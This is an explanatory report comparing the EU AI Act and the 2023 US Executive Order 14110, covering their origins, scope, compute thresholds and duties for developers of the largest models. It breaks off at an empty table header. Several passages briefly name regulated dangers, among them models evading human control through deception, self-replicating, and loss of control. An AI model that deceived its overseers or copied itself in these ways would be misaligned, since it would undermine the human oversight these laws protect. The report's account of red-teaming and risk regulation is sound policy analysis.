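# Regulating generative AI in 2024: the EU AI Act and the US executive order compared

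## What are the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Executive Order 14110 was a set of instructions on AI that President Joe Biden gave US federal agencies on 30 October 2023. In 2024 these were the two leading Western attempts to govern generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio, video or other content resembling the data they learned from. EU lawmakers were already working on the AI Act when the US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they were still working on it when ChatGPT made generative models famous.

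The Act is in force today. The EU amended it in July 2026, partly to postpone its duties for sensitive uses of AI, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). President Donald Trump rescinded the US order on 20 January 2025.

### A law and an instruction

The Act is an EU regulation, the Union's most direct form of law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a regulation. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, then negotiate over the draft until both can adopt the same text. National parliaments have nothing to add before it takes effect: under Article 113 of the AI Act, the regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". (A directive, the EU's other main type of law, sets goals and leaves each country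 to write its own rules for reaching them.)

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, which helps explain the Act's design. Its main legal basis is the treaty article on the single market, while a second article, on personal data, supports a few rules about police use of AI. As the legal scholar Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, lawmakers worried about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but they also feared that member states would each pass their own AI rules and break up the single market. They drew on the EU's existing approach to product safety. Much like a toy or a medical device, an AI system must meet common requirements before a company may sell it.

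An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers they already hold under the Constitution and existing statutes, but cannot give them new statutory powers. So to require anything of private companies, Biden had to rely on an existing statute. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for planned reports from cloud-computing companies about their foreign customers.

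The order encouraged independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to take part but did not require them to, because its definition of "agency" excluded them. In *From Washington to Brussels*, Drake, Hansen and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, write that the Act would impose detailed requirements on those who build and use AI systems, whereas the order gave directions to government agencies and created no new legislative obligations.

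### How each came about

In 2018, the European Commission adopted an AI strategy and appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines. According to Smuha, it was not planning a new law. It reconsidered after the experts pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society groups demanded binding duties and some companies asked for legal certainty. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates its proposal for the AI Act to 21 April 2021.

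That first draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. This works for software that ranks job applications, because its purpose is clear when it is sold, but it works badly for a large language model, which can write a poem, a computer program or a rejection letter. The 2021 draft had no rules for such models, and Smuha credits the spread of generative AI, especially after ChatGPT, with prompting the EU to add some.

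The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. That position already contained a new title on AI systems that can serve many different purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. National governments rarely agree on a new title that fast, so some of them had probably seen the need for one before ChatGPT, which then made the issue a higher priority. In May 2023, two committees of the Parliament agreed on a text with separate duties for providers of "foundation models", as the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported. Negotiators used this term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Parliament, Council and Commission then began three-way talks, known as trilogues.

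The US Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in 2026, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes. Presidents used executive orders instead. Three administrations had issued orders on AI since 2016, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls Biden's, from October 2023, the most comprehensive. His White House had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 and obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. The order went further by requiring some companies to report to the government.

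### Did the order influence the EU negotiations?

By then the European talks were close to either a deal or a collapse. In *The Global Race to Regulate AI*, published on 1 December 2023, Marco Bassini wrote that the US order had put "huge, albeit indirect, pressure on the EU lawmakers". His main evidence was a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, which opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Bassini asked whether pressure from Washington had led the three governments to take this position, and the dates suggest that it mostly had not.

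The EU plan to divide foundation models into tiers predates the US order. At the talks of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested two tiers, possibly divided by size, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). By 24 October Spain, which then chaired the Council, had circulated a version with three tiers, one of which depended on the computing power used in training.

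An industry group and three AI companies, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha, publicly objected to the EU's plan on 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed the US executive order. They argued in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that the new duties would raise costs and slow companies' entry to the market.

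The three governments also acted before they could have studied the US order. Their economy ministers met in Rome on 30 October, the day of the order, and the German minister, Robert Habeck, called for "an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", according to the joint statement reproduced in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*. ANSA's *Italy, France, Germany in Rome to discuss about raw materials* (2023) shows that the Italian minister had announced the date in July, so the order did not prompt the meeting. The ministers' motive was industrial. At the press conference, the French minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained that the EU had invested €5 billion in AI in a year when the United States invested €50 billion, according to AFP's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach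 to AI* (2023).

In mid-November, after the order, French and German officials asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be dropped, arguing that they would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral. The Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting early. This was a harder line than the one taken in Rome. The order may have contributed, but Bassini's only evidence is the sequence of events.

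One could equally expect the order to have had the opposite effect. *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* (Pouget, 2023), published two days after the order, argued that it would reassure hesitant member states because Europe would no longer be alone in restricting advanced AI. The outcome fits Pouget's reading better. Negotiators reached a deal in December after more than 37 hours of talks, and the Brussels news agency Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed". France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of rules, but the deal kept codes only as a supplement to rules. This does not prove Pouget right, because the Parliament had been asking for binding duties since May, months before the order.

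The best evidence that the US order influenced the AI Act concerns the pace of negotiations. In mid-November, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, spoke of an "urge to come to an agreement", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He named the order among the foreign initiatives that the EU was watching, along with Britain's AI safety summit and a G7 code of conduct. The evidence that the order influenced the Act's content is weaker. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a compromise proposal on 1 December and traced one of its duties, internal red-teaming, to the order (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its flaws. The final Act requires such testing of the most capable models, but the Spanish plan of October had already included it.

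The formal steps took another eight months. The Council approved the Act on 21 May 2024, the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### How the AI Act is organised

The Act divides AI systems by risk and prohibits practices in the highest category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the eight prohibited in the 2024 text, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Many of these bans have exceptions, especially for the police.

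High-risk systems are the next class down, and companies may sell them if they meet many requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a car or a medical device, or because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or detecting cheating in exams. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. Before selling the system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. A deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties, though public authorities and some lenders and insurers must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

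Some other systems are subject only to transparency requirements. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, and synthetic images, audio, video and text must be marked as artificially generated. Systems outside all these classes, such as spam filters, face no new requirements.

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities, as Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) summarise it for the European Parliament in *AI Act implementation timeline*. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models have some exemptions. Providers have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. One test for systemic risk is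 the amount of computing power used in training. Both sets of rules can apply to a single product. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, the model's provider is responsible for the model, and the company is responsible for the tool, which is a high-risk system.

Lawmakers staggered the start dates so that companies and regulators could prepare. The 2024 text set this timetable:

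| Part of the Act | Start date as enacted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the listed sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 |

### How the order was organised

Biden's order opened with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure. The country should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy and civil liberties. The federal government should manage its own use of AI well, and the United States should lead abroad. Agencies had to follow these principles when carrying out the order, but the principles imposed no duties on companies.

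*Comparative Global AI Regulation* counts more than a hundred tasks in the executive order. Each typically specified an official, what they had to deliver and a deadline in days. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models. The Secretary of the Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI, including a supplement on generative AI to its existing risk-management framework.

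Some of the order's tasks built on earlier ones, so an instruction to officials could eventually become a duty for companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Once those guidelines were complete, White House officials had 240 days to coordinate steps by each sector's regulators to make suitable parts mandatory. An operator would therefore have had a new duty only after these steps, and only if its own regulator had the legal power to impose one.

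*Comparative Global AI Regulation* calls the order's design "arguably more immediately actionable" than the Act's. That is fair for the officials, since their deadlines started the day Biden signed the order, while the Act's first prohibitions were still more than fifteen months away. It is true for companies only where an agency already had power over them.

### Generative AI and general-purpose models

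The two texts also define different categories of AI. Section 3(p) of the order defined generative AI by its output, as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content, such as images, video, audio or text. The Act's list of definitions omits generative AI. The Act's central term is the general-purpose AI model, which Article 3(63) defines by its breadth, as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other products.

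The model behind a chatbot like ChatGPT meets both definitions, which is why people often use the terms interchangeably. Other models meet only one. A program that only imitates voices is generative but too narrow to be a general-purpose model, so it falls mainly under the Act's transparency duties. A model that classifies and scores many kinds of data for many purposes could be general-purpose without creating new content. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, while the order's definition of generative AI had no such exception.

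The executive order placed its heaviest demands on "dual-use foundation models", whether or not they were generative. These were large, broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing serious security risks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

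## Whom and what did each cover?

### Who had duties

The AI Act assigns duties according to the role a company or public body plays in bringing AI to its users. The current version of Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists providers, deployers, importers, distributors, and manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product. An importer is an EU firm that brings in a system bearing a foreign company's name. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who passes the system on.

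One firm can hold several of these roles. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has a system developed and then puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. A shop that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand is therefore both provider and deployer. People who use AI privately have no duties as deployers.

Biden's order instructed federal officials, and only section 4.2 reached companies directly. The text in the Federal Register called for reports from model developers and from owners of very large computing clusters, and it planned rules for cloud providers. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, counts only one direct requirement on industry, the reports about models. The reports about computing clusters are a second, but two is still very few for an order with more than a hundred tasks.

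The order also used federal funding to influence people it could not bind directly. For example, agencies that fund life-sciences research had to make it a condition of their grants that recipients, such as university laboratories, buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework.

### Reach abroad

The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that sell an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, even if they have no office there. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers when someone uses their system's output in the EU. For example, if an Irish employer sends job applications to a Texan firm that ranks them with its own software, the Act covers the firm because the employer uses the ranking in Ireland, even though the software never leaves Texas. According to Clifford Chance's *EU and US AI regulatory push overlaps across global business*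 (2024), this rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing the Act.

In *AI governance*, Jelinek expected the rule to cause friction with the United States because critics see it as protectionist. Jelinek also described the US order as partly a response to the rule, but the order's text offers little support for this. It does not mention the Act, and it justifies its own cross-border rules by the threat of foreign cyberattacks.

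Those cross-border rules relied on American suppliers to collect information. Under the planned regulations, a US cloud company would have had to report any foreign customer that used its computers to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. It would also have had to cut off foreign resellers that did not supply the same information about their own customers. A reseller in Singapore, for example, would have reported to its American supplier, which would have passed the report to the US government.

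### What each left out

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU had little choice about this, because national security remains the responsibility of its member states. The exclusion depends on the purpose, whoever the user is. It covers a private contractor working for an army, but if the police start using the army's image-recognition software for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use.

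The Act also exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, and most development work before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Many free and open-source systems are exempt too. By contrast, the order's reporting duty for the largest models applied even to companies that were only planning to train one.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only indirectly to cars, aircraft, trains and ships. The EU must take them into account when it writes technical rules for those products. The amendment of July 2026 narrowed the Act's coverage of other products. An AI function that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety part, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to replace some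 of the Act's requirements.

The order's main omission was the independent regulators, which Biden encouraged to act but did not command. In one sentence of the order, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on how tenant-screening software can break the law, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent regulator, "is encouraged to" do so. Biden also encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to consider action against AI-generated robocalls. Agencies of this kind hold much of the federal government's power over banks, telecommunications and competition.

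National security was a smaller gap in the order. Its rules on agencies' own use of AI did not cover national security systems, but Biden gave his advisers 270 days to draft a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses. The president could regulate these uses and chose to do so in another document, whereas the EU had no power to regulate them. Clifford Chance writes that no specific areas fell outside the order, which is roughly true of the topics it addressed but overlooks the independent regulators and the separate treatment of national security.

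### Breadth and depth

The order covered far more subjects than the Act. The Secretary of State had to speed up visas for AI experts. The Department of Health and Human Services had to set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI, and the National Science Foundation had to fund a research network on technologies that protect privacy. The Department of Veterans Affairs had to hold two AI competitions. Other tasks concerned competition among chipmakers, discrimination in housing, the use of AI in criminal sentencing and the planning of the electricity grid.

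Most of this has no counterpart in the Act, which contains no visa rules or research programme. The order did much more to attract talent and fund research, but Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's subjects, with a particular focus on small companies and start-ups. Jelinek's claim that the order promoted competitiveness while the Act does not address it is therefore too strong.

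Where both texts covered the same subject, the Act usually required more. For example, both addressed bias in lending, but the order only encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they supervise to check their lending models for bias against protected groups.

Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses. The provider must examine the training data for bias and take steps to correct it. The lender must assign competent staff to supervise the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI. It must also send the results of its fundamental-rights assessment to the supervisory authority. These duties are much heavier than anything in the order, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them all to 2 December 2027.

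### One chatbot, three users

Suppose a US company sells a customer-service chatbot, built on its own language model, to a German bank, a US bank and a US federal agency. The federal agency was the only customer with new duties in 2024, whereas the German bank is the only one with them in December 2026.

| User | Duties from the Act or the order in 2024 | Duties from the Act or the order in December 2026 |
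|---|---|---|
| German bank | None | Staff AI literacy and the Act's prohibitions |
| US bank | None | None, unless it uses the chatbot in the EU |
| US federal agency | The order's rules on agencies' own use of AI | None |

The German bank had no duties in 2024 because the Act's first rules did not apply until 2 February 2025. Since then, the bank has been barred from using the chatbot for any prohibited practice, such as exploiting a customer's financial distress to push them into a seriously harmful decision. It has also had a duty concerning "AI literacy", which means staff's understanding of the AI they work with. The 2024 text required the bank to do its best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Since July 2026, the bank has only had to take measures to support AI literacy and does not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

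The Act requires the provider to make sure customers are told they are talking to a chatbot, so the American company has to build this notice into its product. The notice has been compulsory since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious that the customer is talking to a machine. If the bank had instead commissioned its own chatbot and run it under its own name, the bank would be the provider and would be responsible for the notice.

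The bank will have more duties if the chatbot also helps decide who gets a loan. A chatbot that only collects an applicant's documents may fall outside the high-risk class, because the Act makes an exception for preparatory tasks. One that uses personal data to judge whether the applicant is likely to repay is profiling, which the exception never covers. The bank would then have the lender's duties described above from 2 December 2027, though it could meet the Act's monitoring duty by following EU financial rules on internal governance.

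If a high-risk system is on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore use an older lending system for years without meeting those duties. This loophole will matter less for systems that are redesigned often, as chatbots tend to be.

The US bank had no new duties in 2024 because the order only made suggestions to its regulators, such as clarifying how far the firms they supervise must vet and monitor AI services bought from others. If a regulator had acted on this suggestion, the bank might have had to investigate the chatbot company before signing a contract. Older laws still applied. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, the Federal Trade Commission had already explained in 2020 how the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to AI that helps to deny people credit. Trump's rescission of the order did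 not repeal that statute. If the bank used the chatbot at a branch in Frankfurt, it would have the same duties under the AI Act as its German competitor.

The order had immediate consequences for the federal agency. It discouraged agencies from banning generative AI and gave the White House budget office until 28 March 2024 to issue guidance, including minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. A chatbot that helped decide benefit claims would probably have needed these safeguards, though one that only told callers the opening hours was unlikely to need them. After Trump rescinded the order, the budget office replaced the Biden-era guidance in April 2025. The agency's current duties therefore come from the Trump administration and from Congress, which had separately required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses.

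### How scholars classify the two

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* reports interviews with regulators and independent experts and rates the AI Act, the US order and texts from Canada, China and Brazil on eleven measures. It leaves out purely voluntary guidelines but includes the order, although it was not a law, because its reporting requirement was enforceable.

They class the order as technology-focused because its duties on companies depended on how powerful a model was, not on how it was used. They class the Act as a hybrid because it regulates both particular uses and general-purpose models. The label for the order fits its few duties on companies but not the rest of it, since whole sections concerned particular uses of AI, including tenant screening, criminal sentencing and drug development.

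The taxonomy also distinguishes horizontal rules, which cover the whole economy, from sectoral ones, which each industry's own regulator applies. It describes the Act as mainly horizontal and the US approach as sectoral. "Sectoral" is a fair description of US law in general, but it fits the order less well because the order set out one plan for the whole economy and then divided the work among the departments in charge of each sector.

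Rules also differ in whether they apply before harm occurs or provide remedies afterwards, for example through lawsuits. The Act relies heavily on prevention, because providers must meet its requirements before they sell a high-risk system. The United States has traditionally relied on remedies, and the taxonomy presents the order as a notable shift towards prevention. The taxonomy overstates this shift by saying that the order mandated safety tests for the most powerful models. Section 4.2 required companies to report test results, which, until official testing guidance existed, meant the results of any relevant tests they had chosen to run.

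Jelinek argued in 2024 that the EU and the US were converging on a "risk-based" approach, despite stark differences in how binding their rules were. Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling their legal languages "structurally incommensurable", meaning that no common measure fits both.

Nizza's evidence comes from software that compares the vocabulary of legal texts. One method gives a high weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. Words that stood out included "high-risk", "provider" and "conformity" in the Act, and "agency", "order" and "guidance" in the US texts. The word "shall" had a weight of 0.71 in the US texts and 0.36 in the Act.

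These weights mostly reflect how often each word occurs, because the method compared only two bodies of text, and whether a word appeared in one or both added little information. The weights also don't show who has to obey a "shall", often a company in the Act and usually an official in a presidential order.

The larger problem is that Nizza did not analyse Biden's order. The US texts in the study were four orders that Trump signed in 2025, on subjects such as AI exports and permits for data centres. Nizza contrasts these with Biden's order, which the paper describes as "normatively dense", a quality Nizza otherwise associates with the EU. The study is therefore weak evidence about the two instruments of 2024.

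Jelinek's claim is more accurate, but only for parts of the order. In the Act, risk is a legal category that determines what a system's provider and deployer must do. In most of the order, risk only helped to decide which problems officials should work on. There were two important exceptions. Both governments imposed special duties on the largest models, which they identified by training compute. The order also directed the budget office to identify government uses of AI that it would presume to affect rights or safety, and to set minimum safeguards for them. This resembles the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it applied only to federal agencies.

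The order had nothing comparable for private companies that merely use AI, such as the US bank. The two governments largely agreed on which risks mattered, but the EU was willing to impose duties on ordinary businesses, while Biden mostly was not, or lacked the power to. The texts can still be compared despite this large difference, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* rates both on the same measures.

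The convergence was also short-lived. Jelinek had warned that a new administration could revoke the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Nizza's description of two systems with little in common fits later US policy much better than it fits Biden's order.

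## What did each ask of developers of the largest models?

Both governments used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to decide which AI models deserved special attention. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The executive order's main reporting threshold was ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The AI Act requires developers above its threshold to reduce their models' risks, whereas the executive order only required developers above its threshold to report to the government.

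### How to calculate training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces, called tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For every token, the computers carry out about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. This gives a standard estimate:

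Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The compute estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. This is nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of the US one. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while the US order's compute rule did not apply to it.

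A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe both methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They add that complex model designs make the estimates harder and that the field needs a standard way of counting.

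### Which models the EU treats as general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality" and gives no numerical threshold. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission published guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had suggested 10²² operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick.

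The Commission chose 10²³ because it is typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. By the formula above, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

This test is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech could exceed 10²³ operations and still be too narrow to qualify, while a smaller model could qualify if it is competent at many tasks. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

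Many companies fine-tune another firm's model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so hardly anyone who adapts the model will reach it. A company that did could limit its documentation to its own changes, but it would also have the extra duties for systemic risk, because its model would be above the EU's line of 10²⁵ operations. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's guide *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

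### What every provider must document

Article 53 requires each provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, test results, computing resources and energy consumption, and the AI Office can ask for it at any time.

The provider must also prepare information for companies that build products on its model, and offer it without waiting for a request. The information covers what the model can do, which uses the provider allows and how to connect the model to other software. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model needs these details to meet its own duties for a high-risk system.

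Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Meta still has several months to make the changes Llama 3.1 needs.

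### What happens above 10²⁵ operations

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has such capabilities, but the provider can argue otherwise.

Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, gives the reason. People may understand a model's full abilities only after its release (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 51 AI Act*, a law firm's edition of the text). A developer can calculate compute much earlier. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which another AI model generates.

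A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they usually know before training ends. Meta could have calculated Llama's training compute as soon as it chose the number of parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues propose starting the duty to notify when a company commits resources to the main training run, and they ask for a clearer rule on how certain the company must be.

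When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It considers, among other things, the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

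The Act is less clear about powerful models that a company never releases. Recital 97 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 97*) exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A bank that used its own model to screen loan applicants would not qualify. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. The Act also excludes models that companies use only for research before release, and this exclusion could apply to an AI developer's strongest unreleased model. But Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

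### The extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and mitigate any systemic risks to the EU that could come from developing, selling or using them.

Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. Under the Act, serious incidents include a death and the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

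Systemic risk is a broad category that includes, in Recital 110, weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, disinformation, discrimination and harm to privacy. The Commission gave a shorter list when it gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. According to its press release in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

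Article 55 does not specify which tests are sufficient or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, published two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, fills in some of these details. Providers may comply without following the Code, but they must then persuade the Commission that their method is adequate.

The Code's transparency chapter is for all providers of general-purpose models and includes a standard form for the documentation Article 53 requires. Its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. They must write a Safety and Security Framework that explains how they identify and analyse risks, what level of risk they accept and which safeguards they will use. Before releasing a model, they must report to the AI Office how they applied this framework to it. If the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria, they must reduce it before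 going ahead.

The safety chapter also covers a company's internal organisation, which Article 55 does not mention. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study, describes four responsibilities each company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, the head of a product team could own the risk that a model helps hackers, while a central safety team monitors it, internal auditors check the work and a board committee oversees everyone. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder for a regulator to check.

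Companies write their own frameworks under this system, so two of them could accept different levels of risk for similar models. Outside testers could reveal such differences. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent those testers should be, as described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

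The July 2026 amendment did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the duties in Articles 53 and 55. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the main change to this chapter is who judges whether a code of practice is adequate. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, shared this task. The Commission now decides after consulting the Board.

### What section 4.2 of the order required

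Section 4.2 required reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The full definition in the Federal Register set a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters and included models that could easily be modified to perform well at dangerous tasks. The tasks it listed were helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous requests.

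Companies had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. Weights are the main part of a model's parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission.

Third, companies had to report the results of red-teaming and any steps they had taken to make the model safer. Until NIST, the federal standards body, issued guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to cover any tests the companies had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

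The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters were subject to reporting, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary set a definition, the order's default compute thresholds applied. These counted both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching from one to the other.

#### A lower line for biology

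For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the US threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That is about ten times the US biological threshold but only a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate the model anyway. This is possible, but the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, and its guidelines focus on language, images and video. The order dealt with this danger more directly.

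#### Reports on computing clusters

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in machines housed in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is the capacity of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the leading AI chips of 2023.

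At full speed, such a cluster would reach the order's general reporting threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training is slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If the cluster ran at 40% of its maximum speed, training would take about 29 days. The rule therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks, whether or not their owners planned to. The AI Act has no similar duty for owners of computing clusters.

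### Reducing risk or disclosing it

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives a beginner useful help in making a dangerous virus. The order would have required a company above the compute threshold to report this result and describe any safeguards it had added. Section 4.2 neither required the company to add safeguards nor gave the Secretary of Commerce power to stop the release. The AI Act requires the company to mitigate the risk.

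| | AI Act | Executive order, section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
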